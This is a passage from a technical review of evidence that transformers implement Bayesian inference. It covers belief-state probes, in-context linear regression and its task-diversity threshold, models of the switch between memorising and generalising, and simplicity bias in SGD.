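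Dalal and colleagues also gave the swap task to five commercial language models. The models' forecasts generally became more certain with more evidence, as they should. However, GPT-4o's entropy error was 0.60 bits, about 55 times that of the small network trained on the task. The average error in the probability of the swap class was 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.004 for the small network.

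This comparison favours the small network, as Dalal and colleagues acknowledge. The network was trained on exactly this task, and they could read its complete forecasts. For the commercial models, they had only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, or 20 sampled answers per question. The prompt specified only that the function was a bijection, not that half the functions were swaps, so even a perfect Bayesian with a different prior would have shown an error. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so its results don't describe current models.

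### Beliefs inside the network

All these comparisons are between outputs, so they bear on the functional claim. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the posterior inside the network. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a single hidden Markov model with three states. After seeing part of a sequence, an exact Bayesian would assign a probability to each state. This set of probabilities, called a belief state, can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal.

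The transformer trained only on the symbols. Shai and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the exact belief state from the 64 numbers in its final layer, and the predictions reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the belief states among the sequences.

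In another process, two random bits precede a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Different belief states can give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for later ones. The distances between the transformer's representations closely followed the distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). For distances between next-bit forecasts, the R² was only 0.31. The network therefore retained information about later bits, although Shai and colleagues could recover it well only by combining activations from all the layers.

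They also cite later work that found belief states in recurrent networks, so the LSTM's failure in the wind tunnel doesn't show that recurrent networks in general cannot track a hidden state. The wind tunnel was harder in that its transition and emission matrices changed with every sequence.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained transformers on hidden Markov models with four states and found that a probe could recover the exact beliefs from their activations. A probe given only the last four tokens did at least as well, and a probe on untrained transformers did almost as well. A successful probe may therefore show only that the information was present in the recent input, so researchers also need to test whether the network uses it.

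X also intervened on the trained networks by replacing the activation at one position with the average activation for a chosen state. When the symbols gave clear evidence about the state, the replacement moved the forecast closer to the correct one for that state, and the KL divergence fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Inserting the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.94. These selective effects disappeared when the symbols gave little evidence about the state.

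In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran a similar test on the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. A standard regression probe recovered the belief states almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the directions it found had almost no effect on the forecasts. Most of the probe's weight was on a direction in which the activations hardly varied. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, had a squared error about 40 times as large, but changing the activations along its directions shifted the forecasts mostly as the altered beliefs implied.

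This result supports a causal role for something like a belief state, and it shows that the most accurate probe can point to the wrong part of the network. However, the activations that Emneby and colleagues changed could represent the forecast for the next token rather than a belief about the hidden state, because they intervened just before the output and every belief state in this process implies a different forecast. An intervention on the process with three related bits could distinguish these possibilities, because different beliefs can share a forecast there.

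In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how a transformer calculates its beliefs. The forward algorithm processes a sequence one step at a time, but an attention layer processes all positions at once. In the one-layer networks they studied, attention added up a separate correction for each earlier token, giving older tokens less weight. For one process, their theory predicted that the weight would be multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, and the trained network's attention matched this closely.

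Adding separate corrections only approximates Bayes' rule, and the activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the exact one. The MLP that followed transformed it to closely match the exact fractal. These findings support a modest form of the mechanistic claim, in which the network works with quantities that resemble beliefs but doesn't carry out the forward algorithm.

The match may also have a limit. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 such transformers for ten million steps, and their internal representations moved steadily closer to the exact posteriors. In a single run of 100 million steps, however, the error eventually rose again and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a transformer of finite size cannot express the exact posterior, so the network may settle on a nearby representation that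 it can produce.

### What an exact match leaves open

A network could produce the bijection posterior by spreading the probability equally over the outputs that haven't appeared. It would need to keep track of at most 20 used symbols, with no calculation over 10¹⁸ bijections. Like the coin counter, such a network satisfies the functional claim without storing a probability for each hypothesis.

Matching outputs cannot distinguish genuine Bayesian inference from mimicry. Agarwal and colleagues can reply that they claim only that the network computes the right function from inputs to outputs, but they also present their results as a way to make that distinction. In the bijection network, removing any layer increased the error more than tenfold, and deeper layers attended to the options that were still possible. This evidence doesn't settle the question either, because a network that merely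 kept track of unused outputs might well do the same.

Dalal and colleagues address a similar objection, that their network is "just counting constraints". They reply that Bayesian model selection is exactly this, because the posterior depends on how many functions in each class still fit the evidence. The reply is reasonable, and their task is harder to solve with a simple rule because the correct forecast blends the predictions of two classes in proportions that change with each pair. A compact formula could still produce that forecast, so identifying the mechanism requires looking inside the network.

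The results also don't necessarily apply to language models. Agarwal and colleagues describe their tasks as a lower bound. They argue that success shows transformers can implement Bayesian inference, and that if a network fails on such clean problems, there is little reason to expect such inference in natural language. The first point is sound if it refers to the functional claim. The second is weaker, because the same small architecture mastered swaps but failed at multiplication followed by addition, which suggests that failure at one task is a poor guide to performance on another.

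Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether large language models contain similar structures. Shai and colleagues expect that such models would have to compress their beliefs, because natural language has too many hidden states for the network to represent each one separately. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion weights, and found 13 groups of features that might represent them. In five groups, the features together predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson altered the activations to steer the model's text. Three control groups of random features scored about as well on steering as most of the real groups. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

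These tests are also limited because the training and test tasks come from the same distribution. The test bijections are new, but each has 20 symbols in the familiar format, and the same rule solves them all. *A Research Question*, an online note, explains why success on such tests doesn't determine what a network will do elsewhere. Suppose every coin in training has a probability of heads of either 1/3 or 2/3, and the network is then given a fair coin. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. After 505 heads and 495 tails, an exact Bayesian has odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of 2/3 and forecasts heads with a probability of almost 0.67, although only about half the tosses have been heads. Sequences like this almost never occur in training, so the network could match the Bayesian on every training coin and still forecast 0.67, 0.5 or something else for this one.

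## Linear regression tests of whether models go beyond their training tasks

A network trained only on coins with a bias of 1/3 or 2/3 could respond to a fair coin in several ways. Linear regression experiments study the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers choose how many tasks to train a network on, test it on new tasks, and compare its predictions with those of two Bayesian predictors, one with a prior over only the training tasks and the other with a prior over all linear functions.

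### Learning a linear function from the prompt

The set-up comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022). A linear function multiplies each input number by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. If x is a list of 20 inputs and w a list of 20 coefficients, the output is y = w·x. For each prompt, a program draws new coefficients and inputs from a standard normal distribution. The network receives pairs of x and y, but not w, and must predict y for a new x.

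Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on such prompts. Its squared error, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard fitting method, needs 20 examples to recover the coefficient vector w exactly. With fewer, no method can recover all of w, and the network came close to the best possible answer, which uses only the part of w that the examples determine.

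The network was trained on 32 million sets of coefficients. If it had used the best match among them, its error would have been about 0.2. Another network trained on only 10,000 sets had a low error similar to the first network's, although using its best match would have given an error of about 0.5. These results refute the pattern-matching hypothesis for this problem if resemblance means closeness to a training task.

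The network, trained without noise, also did fairly well when Garg and colleagues added noise to the outputs or made the new input twice as large as usual. This weakens the objection that the other test prompts had the same format and range of numbers as the training prompts.

### Gradient descent inside the network

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues proposed that a transformer's layers solve such problems by imitating gradient descent. Suppose a learner starts with every coefficient at zero and takes one step to reduce its squared error on the examples. With a step size of η, its prediction for a new input x is

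η Σ y_i (x_i · x)

where the sum runs over the examples. A simplified attention head can calculate this by using x_i · x as the weight on each output y_i.

According to *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023), von Oswald's and Akyürek's teams both showed that transformers with one attention layer learn to carry out one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald's team also showed that several layers can simulate several steps, and Akyürek's team found that larger networks came closer to Bayesian inference. With unlimited training tasks and noisy outputs, Bayesian inference here means ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero.

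Gradient descent and Bayesian inference are therefore compatible descriptions. Panwar and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that a small network can implement. The claim that trained transformers actually carry out gradient descent is less secure. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) caution that researchers had constructed weights that would do so, but needed more experiments to show that trained transformers use them. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a version of the gradient descent account for classification.

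### Two Bayesian answers to the same prompt

Garg and colleagues' main experiment used new coefficients for every prompt. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed list of M tasks from a standard normal distribution and trained a network only on those, adding noise with variance σ² to the outputs. They compared the network with two ideal predictors.

The memorising predictor has a prior that gives each of the M training tasks the same probability and every other task zero. Its estimate of the coefficients is the posterior mean:

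ŵ = Σ w_i exp(−E_i / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−E_i / 2σ²)

Both sums run over the training tasks, and E_i is the total squared error of task i on the examples in the prompt. No predictor can have a lower expected loss on the training tasks.

Ridge regression is the Bayesian solution when the prior is a standard normal distribution over all possible coefficients:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the example inputs, one per row, y lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. With a single coefficient, the formula reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

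Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3. The new task is w = 6, and every example happens to have x = 1 and zero noise, so every output is 6. After ten examples, the total squared error is 250 for w = 1 and 90 for w = 3. The memorising predictor therefore gives w = 3 e⁸⁰ times as much weight as w = 1 and estimates 3.0. Ridge regression estimates 60/11, or about 5.45.

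| Examples | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 5.45 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 5.94 |

The two predictors agree after one example, so only longer prompts can distinguish them here. The memorising predictor never goes above 3, the largest coefficient in its prior. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1/11 would also give 5.45 after ten examples, so this answer alone couldn't show whether a network uses gradient descent.

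### A threshold in the number of training tasks

In Raventós and colleagues' main experiments, each task had eight coefficients, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. They trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in total. The number of training tasks went up to about a million.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising predictor. It was close to optimal on those tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression, doing much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks but slightly worse on the training tasks.

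Raventós and colleagues next increased the amount of training without adding tasks, which should have pushed the network towards the memorising predictor. It did so only when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, more training brought the network closer to ridge regression. A shortage of data cannot easily explain this, because with 32,768 tasks the original training run already included each task about 3,900 times.

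Further tests address other simple explanations:

- **Tasks between training tasks:** Raventós and colleagues tested the network on new tasks midway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks it did no better than the memorising predictor, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.
- **Blurred memory:** The network might have stored the tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues therefore replaced each task in the memorising predictor's prior with a small cloud of similar tasks, choosing the size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better.
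- **Too little training:** A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and four times as much training didn't change it.
- **A different source of tasks:** When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one, networks above the threshold matched the ideal predictor for that distribution.

The Laplace result shows that the networks had learned something about the distribution from which their finite list of training tasks was drawn, rather than defaulting to ridge regression.

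The threshold rose with the number of coefficients, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 coefficients to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. This is slow compared with the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible coefficients, which rises exponentially. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions less accurate. Adding layers or widening the small network raised its threshold, while widening the main network had no effect.

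Raventós and colleagues conclude that solving new tasks depends on departing from the Bayesian estimator for the pretraining tasks. This refutes the strictest posterior account for these networks. It also refutes the pattern-matching hypothesis if resemblance means closeness to a pretraining task, although that hypothesis would predict the results with up to 64 tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly finds, using a different measure of diversity, that diverse training can let a model generalise to regions where the training distribution has zero probability density.

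The new tasks were all linear functions, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can learn an entirely different kind of rule. It also doesn't give a threshold for language models. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them.

### Networks that generalise and then specialise

Panwar and colleagues found closer agreement with Bayesian inference when they trained networks on mixtures of whole families of functions. One experiment mixed two families of linear functions with ten coefficients, one with a first coefficient of 3 and the other with −3. The network's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian posterior mean at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't need a separate step to identify the family before solving the problem.

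Another experiment used curves made from waves of different frequencies. When low frequencies were more common in training, the network's predictions favoured them if it had seen only a few examples. Training with more high frequencies reversed this bias, as the posterior account predicts. In a simpler regression problem, the order of the examples did not affect the network's performance, as the account requires for exchangeable data.

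Panwar and colleagues then repeated Raventós and colleagues' experiment and followed the errors throughout training.

| Training tasks | Performance on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | Never generalised |
| 16 to 64 | Generalised partly, with no later decline |
| 128 to 2,048 | Matched ridge regression, then got worse |
| 4,096 or more | Generalised fully, with no decline |

The networks with 128 to 2,048 tasks first learned a general method and then partly replaced it with one that suited the training tasks better. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found the same sequence and attributed it to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), too, the loss on test data rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there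 are many.

Models can also lose in-context learning on tasks other than regression. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer transformer to label images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and one to classify. Each class kept the same label throughout training, and the prompt always included examples of the same class as the image to classify, so the network could either memorise the labels or copy them from the prompt.

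To find out which strategy the network used, Singh and colleagues tested it on prompts with randomly reassigned labels, so it could answer correctly only by using the examples in the prompt. Its accuracy on these prompts rose and later fell, while its training loss kept decreasing. Making the network deeper didn't reliably prevent the decline. Using more classes slowed it, and L2 regularisation, another penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent it.

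While in-context learning lasts, it is evidence against the pattern-matching hypothesis, because the network gives familiar images labels that contradict its training. Its later decline is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it shows that ordinary training can replace a more general strategy with memorised associations.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 fixed Markov chains with ten possible tokens, then compared the models' forecasts with those of four algorithms. Two of the algorithms retrieved the most probable training chains, and the other two estimated the probabilities from the prompt alone. Each approach had one version that used the frequencies of single tokens and another that used the frequencies of token pairs.

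The networks' performance on new chains improved abruptly at about 64 training chains. With 128 chains, a network learned to estimate probabilities by counting pairs of tokens but then drifted back towards retrieval. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it used the pair-counting method, perhaps because it had more room to memorise. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from neurons in networks that relied on retrieval, but not when the network used the pair-counting method. This is preliminary evidence that the two approaches differ inside the network as well as in its outputs.

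### A Bayesian model of the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that the results are Bayesian at a higher level. The memorising predictor is Bayesian with a prior over the training tasks, and ridge regression is Bayesian with a prior over the distribution they came from. They treat these two predictors as competing hypotheses and model training as a process that changes the probability of each. The network's forecast is then

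p M + (1 − p) G

where M is the memorising predictor's forecast, G is the forecast of the generalising predictor (ridge regression in this case), and p is the probability that training has given to M. The odds on M depend on the following equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is than G's on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of M and G, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing each predictor's code and data and counting the bits. M has to store the whole list of tasks, so its complexity rises as the list grows.

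Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours G. As N increases, M's lower loss counts for more and can eventually outweigh its complexity. This explains why a network might generalise first and specialise later, and why the change takes longer when there are more tasks. The explanation assumes that networks prefer simple solutions, which is a separate debate.

The equation has three free parameters:

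- α reduces the benefit of further training, because networks learn less from each new sequence than an ideal Bayesian would.
- β controls how strongly complexity counts against a predictor.
- γ sets how much the difference in loss matters.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on linear regression, classification, and a task called "balls and urns", in which a network estimates how often each type of ball comes out of an urn. They used 72 combinations of network and task settings, each with 11 training runs that differed in the number of tasks. For each combination, they fitted the three parameters to the networks' outputs in 80% of the conditions (each a particular number of tasks and training steps) and kept the other 20% for testing.

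The model fit the networks' predictions very closely, explaining 97% of their variation on average in linear regression. The rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. Park and colleagues' method, which fits a separate mixture in every condition, would have needed more than 900 parameters for many of the combinations, compared with three for this model.

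The model also predicts when a network should switch from generalising to memorising. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N* = [ln 2 (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity makes the switch take four times as long. In the urn experiments, the switching time rose faster than the number of tasks, as predicted. Two further runs, one with 256 urns for two million steps and one with 512 urns for ten million, moved towards memorising more slowly than the model predicted.

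### Does the Bayesian model predict the threshold?

The general objection to choosing a prior after seeing the results applies only partly here. The process that generated the data determines both M and G, so Wurgaft and colleagues couldn't adjust them to fit. But they did fit α, β and γ to the networks' outputs, and these parameters determine where the switch occurs. For example, wider networks memorised more, and the model captured this through a lower fitted value of β. The model therefore relates the switching points in different conditions to each other, but it doesn't predict the threshold of a network that nobody has trained. The test conditions also came from the same range as the fitted ones.

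Wurgaft and colleagues also changed the complexity measure after seeing some of the results. In three classification conditions, the networks memorised short lists more readily than the model predicted, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five, which improved the fit. They report this openly and treat it as a limitation of their measure. The change still adjusts the prior to fit the results, although it is a small adjustment among 72 combinations.

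Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute whether Raventós and colleagues' threshold is permanent. They found that networks could get closer to both predictors during training while approaching the memorising one faster. For example, a network's distance from ridge regression might fall from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance from the memorising predictor falls from 0.30 to 0.24. The network has moved closer to ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues would say, but it has moved further towards the memorising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues infer that it would probably specialise eventually, though this might take a very long time.

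They call this a refutation, but their evidence is limited. They point to regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, whereas the threshold for Raventós and colleagues' small network was between 2,048 and 4,096. The experiments also differed in noise and prompt length, so the thresholds may not be comparable. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports a lasting threshold for a given network. With more than about 256 Markov chains, its model memorised only some of them, and extrapolating the trend suggests that it would memorise none beyond about 5,000. Limited capacity could reconcile the two views, since a large enough network might always specialise eventually, while a smaller one might never be able to.

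Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, come closer to a real prediction. They study the urn task and derive how much data each strategy needs, without fitting any parameters to the networks. An ideal Bayesian who has to learn D urns with K types of ball from N sequences of length T has an average excess loss of about

D(K − 1) / (2NT)

With 512 urns and 32 types of ball, a network has 15,872 numbers to learn. With ten training draws per number, the excess loss is 0.05 nats, or about 0.07 bits. Doubling the number of urns doubles the data needed to learn these numbers, but doesn't change the data needed to learn the general counting rule. With many urns, a network should therefore learn to count first and specialise in the training urns later. Trained transformers closely followed these predictions. The theory predicts the crossover for urns, but it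 doesn't give the threshold for linear regression.

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula is also not fully Bayesian, because its weights on M and G depend only on training, whereas a full Bayesian would also update them from the prompt. In the earlier example with w = 6, suppose that training has given M and G equal weight. After ten examples, the formula gives 4.23, halfway between M's estimate of 3.0 and G's estimate of 5.45. But the ten examples are more than a trillion times as probable under the standard normal prior as under the list containing only 1 and 3, so a full Bayesian would estimate 5.45.

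Wurgaft and colleagues tested their model only on prompts from the training tasks, and say that extending it to new tasks is an important next step. Park and colleagues, by contrast, fitted the weights of their mixtures on familiar chains and found that these weights predicted how a network's performance on new chains would change during training. This suggests that the balance between strategies may not shift much from prompt to prompt. If so, the model is a better description of what training produces than of how a network reasons about an unfamiliar task.

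The model doesn't support the pattern-matching hypothesis. Its memorising predictor comes closest to retrieving familiar patterns, but it dominates only when there are few tasks or training has gone on long enough. Even then, it combines the training tasks, weighted by how well each fits the prompt, which can involve more than finding the nearest match.

A network can also learn to infer the prior itself. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, gave a small transformer 20 related datasets before the one it had to predict. The coefficients in all of them came from a distribution with the same mean, which was between −8 and 8 during training. For means in this range, the network's forecasts closely matched those of a hierarchical Bayesian model that inferred the mean from the same data. The network did better than this model when the mean was outside the range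 and the final dataset had few examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network can extrapolate to new priors. This resembles Raventós and colleagues' result, but with a range of priors instead of a list of tasks. A Bayesian model with a wider range of possible means could also handle these cases.

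## Whether training itself resembles Bayesian inference over functions

Wurgaft and colleagues' model of training relies on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions. Researchers have studied this tendency mostly in image classifiers, where it may explain why large networks generalise. These networks often have far more weights than training examples, and in 2016 Zhang and colleagues showed that they can memorise images with random labels. Such a network could also memorise correctly labelled images and then label new ones badly.

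Suppose a network has learned to sort 10,000 handwritten digits into odd and even, and must now sort 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new digits, or about 10³⁰, and a large network could produce any of them while still classifying every training digit correctly. More than half of these labellings have between 47 and 53 errors. Trained networks make about two errors on average, although only about one labelling in 10²⁵ has three or fewer.

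### Random weights as a prior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, propose a Bayesian explanation. Each function that the network could compute is a hypothesis, and its prior probability P(f) is the chance that a network with random weights computes it. The posterior is zero for any function that gets a training example wrong. For every function f that fits the training set S,

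P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The data eliminate functions but don't change the relative probabilities of those that remain. If random weights produce function A once in a thousand draws and function B once in a million, and both fit the data, A is 1,000 times as probable as B.

Random weights produce some functions far more often than others. Mingard and colleagues describe a proof for the perceptron, a single unit that outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero and "no" otherwise. With random weights, every possible number of "yes" outputs is equally likely. A perceptron with seven yes-or-no inputs has 128 possible input combinations, and the probability that it outputs "no" for all of them is 1 in 128. If a coin toss decided each output, the probability would be 1 in 2¹²⁸.

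For larger networks, Mingard and colleagues use an upper limit from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) estimates the function's complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that describes it. a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit by a factor of 1,024. The formula doesn't guarantee a simplicity bias, because it would also hold if all functions were equally probable. Some networks with large random weights and certain activation functions lose the bias as they get deeper.

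A preference for simple functions helps only when the right answer is simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that such explanations assume simpler models are better. Mingard and colleagues accept that the data matter, and cite an estimate that images of digits vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, although each has 784 pixels. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks instead favour patterns that are frequent in their training data, and that frequent patterns in nature tend to be simple. The two explanations make different predictions for a pattern that is simple but rare.

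### How often training finds each function

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, works on a small batch of examples at a time. Mingard and colleagues tested whether it finds each function about as often as the posterior implies. They trained the same network between 10,000 and a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once the network made no training errors. They identified each function by the labels it gave a fixed test set of 50 or 100 items, and counted how often each set of labels appeared.

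They estimated the posterior using a Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network with random weights, and sampled functions from the process's posterior. Drawing random weights until a network happened to fit 10,000 images wasn't feasible. One of their two loss functions required a further approximation, which made the estimates less accurate.

The main experiment trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to classify digits as odd or even. Mingard and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews, and a small network on radar measurements of the ionosphere. The table compares the digit results with a run in which 20% of the training labels were random. The test set had 100 digits for the main experiment and 50 for the run with random labels.

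| | Correct labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error, posterior samples | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Average test error, SGD | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Posterior probability on functions that both methods found | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| SGD probability on functions that both methods found | 97.7% | 24.3% |

With correct labels, the same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two probabilities for a given function usually differed by less than a factor of ten. This is close agreement given that the average function that fits has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, though it would be loose in forecasting, where a factor of ten separates a 5% chance from a 50% chance. With random labels, SGD still found nearly all the probable functions but also many improbable ones. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the two methods agree only when the prior strongly favours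 a few functions.

The optimiser's settings also changed the results. With Adam, a variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14%. The prior over functions doesn't depend on either setting, so it cannot explain these differences. Mingard and colleagues reply that the prior explains why networks generalise at all, while the optimiser accounts for smaller improvements. This distinction is reasonable for their classifiers, since these error rates are all far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

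### Training without gradient descent

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test, without gradient descent, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They drew random weights repeatedly until a network labelled every training image correctly. This "guess-and-check" method samples from the exact posterior of a real network, so it doesn't need to approximate the network as infinitely wide. It is feasible only for tiny datasets. If each label were a coin toss, fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 attempts on average, and fitting 32 would take about four billion.

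Chiang's slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe fitting a network with more than 10,000 weights to between 2 and 32 images from two classes. The network was large enough to fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Networks with guessed weights generalised about as well as those trained with SGD when their training losses were similar. Without that restriction, SGD did much better.

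Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attribute the similarity to a poor choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD with such large weights that the loss became tiny as soon as the labels were right, and training almost stopped. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD reached an average accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for guess-and-check. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check hardly changed. Widening the network improved accuracy with SGD but not with guess-and-check, while adding depth harmed both about equally.

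SGD therefore found better functions in this experiment than a posterior sample typically would, which means it was not sampling from the posterior. But the experiment used 16 images, and Mingard and colleagues had found closer agreement between SGD and the posterior with more data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied training sets of intermediate size. They gave each weight only two possible values and used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings produced each combination of training and test accuracy. In three networks, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes, the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

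Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random sampling can generalise in principle. They consider a network of width W and depth D with weights chosen uniformly from all those that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the large network's error rate is, with high probability, at most about

wdWD / n

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2, the numerator is 200,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. The proof works because a large network can reproduce the small one in a vast number of ways, so such settings greatly outnumber those that fit the examples and generalise badly. The result covers a type of network called ReLU. For matrix factorisation, a simpler problem, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) finds that guess-and-check gets worse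 with width and better with depth, so random sampling is not equally good for every architecture.

### From classifiers to language models

Mingard and colleagues' method would take a great deal of computation for a language model, because it requires training the same network thousands of times. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead estimates the prior probability of the region around a trained network in which the predictions stay nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimate was one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

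This tiny figure doesn't refute the Bayesian explanation. The posterior depends on how the trained network compares with others that predict the text equally well, and Scherlis and Belrose didn't measure those for Pythia. They did make a similar comparison for an image classifier, where the region around the final network was smaller when they trained it to do badly on extra images while still fitting its training data, as a simplicity bias would predict. They consider their results broadly consistent with the idea that a network's architecture favours simple functions, but they think training probably doesn't sample from the posterior in real networks. One reason is that gradient descent settles faster in directions where the loss is steep, which distorts the distribution of the final weights.

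The choice of optimiser also affects language models. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that sharpness-aware minimisation, an alternative to ordinary gradient descent, gave a lower test loss when fine-tuning Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, but took more than six times as long. The paper attributes the improvement to a weaker simplicity bias. However, it measures this bias by how unevenly a network learns different features, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mingard and colleagues.

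A further objection is that one training run yields only one sample, even if training does sample from the posterior. Suppose functions with 70% of the posterior probability label an image as odd and the rest label it as even. A Bayesian would report a 70% chance of odd, but a single sampled function gives only one of the two labels. Developers can train several networks and average their predictions, and Mingard and colleagues see their own results as support for this practice. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate, if set up appropriately, can also produce approximate posterior samples as it moves around an optimum. These samples represent uncertainty near that optimum. A language model with one fixed set of weights gives probabilities for the next token, but these don't show how much other well-fitting models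 would disagree.

### Predicting with short programs

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, takes the preference for simplicity to its limit. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer can run, and a program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). The predictor keeps every program whose output begins with the data so far, and forecasts the next symbol from their combined weights. Suppose only two programs produce "01010101", a 10-bit program that continues with "0" and an 18-bit program that continues with "1". The shorter program has 256 times the weight, so the predicted probability of "0" is 256/257, or about 99.6%. If the shortest program that generates a binary sequence has N bits, the predictor's best guess can be wrong at most N times, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

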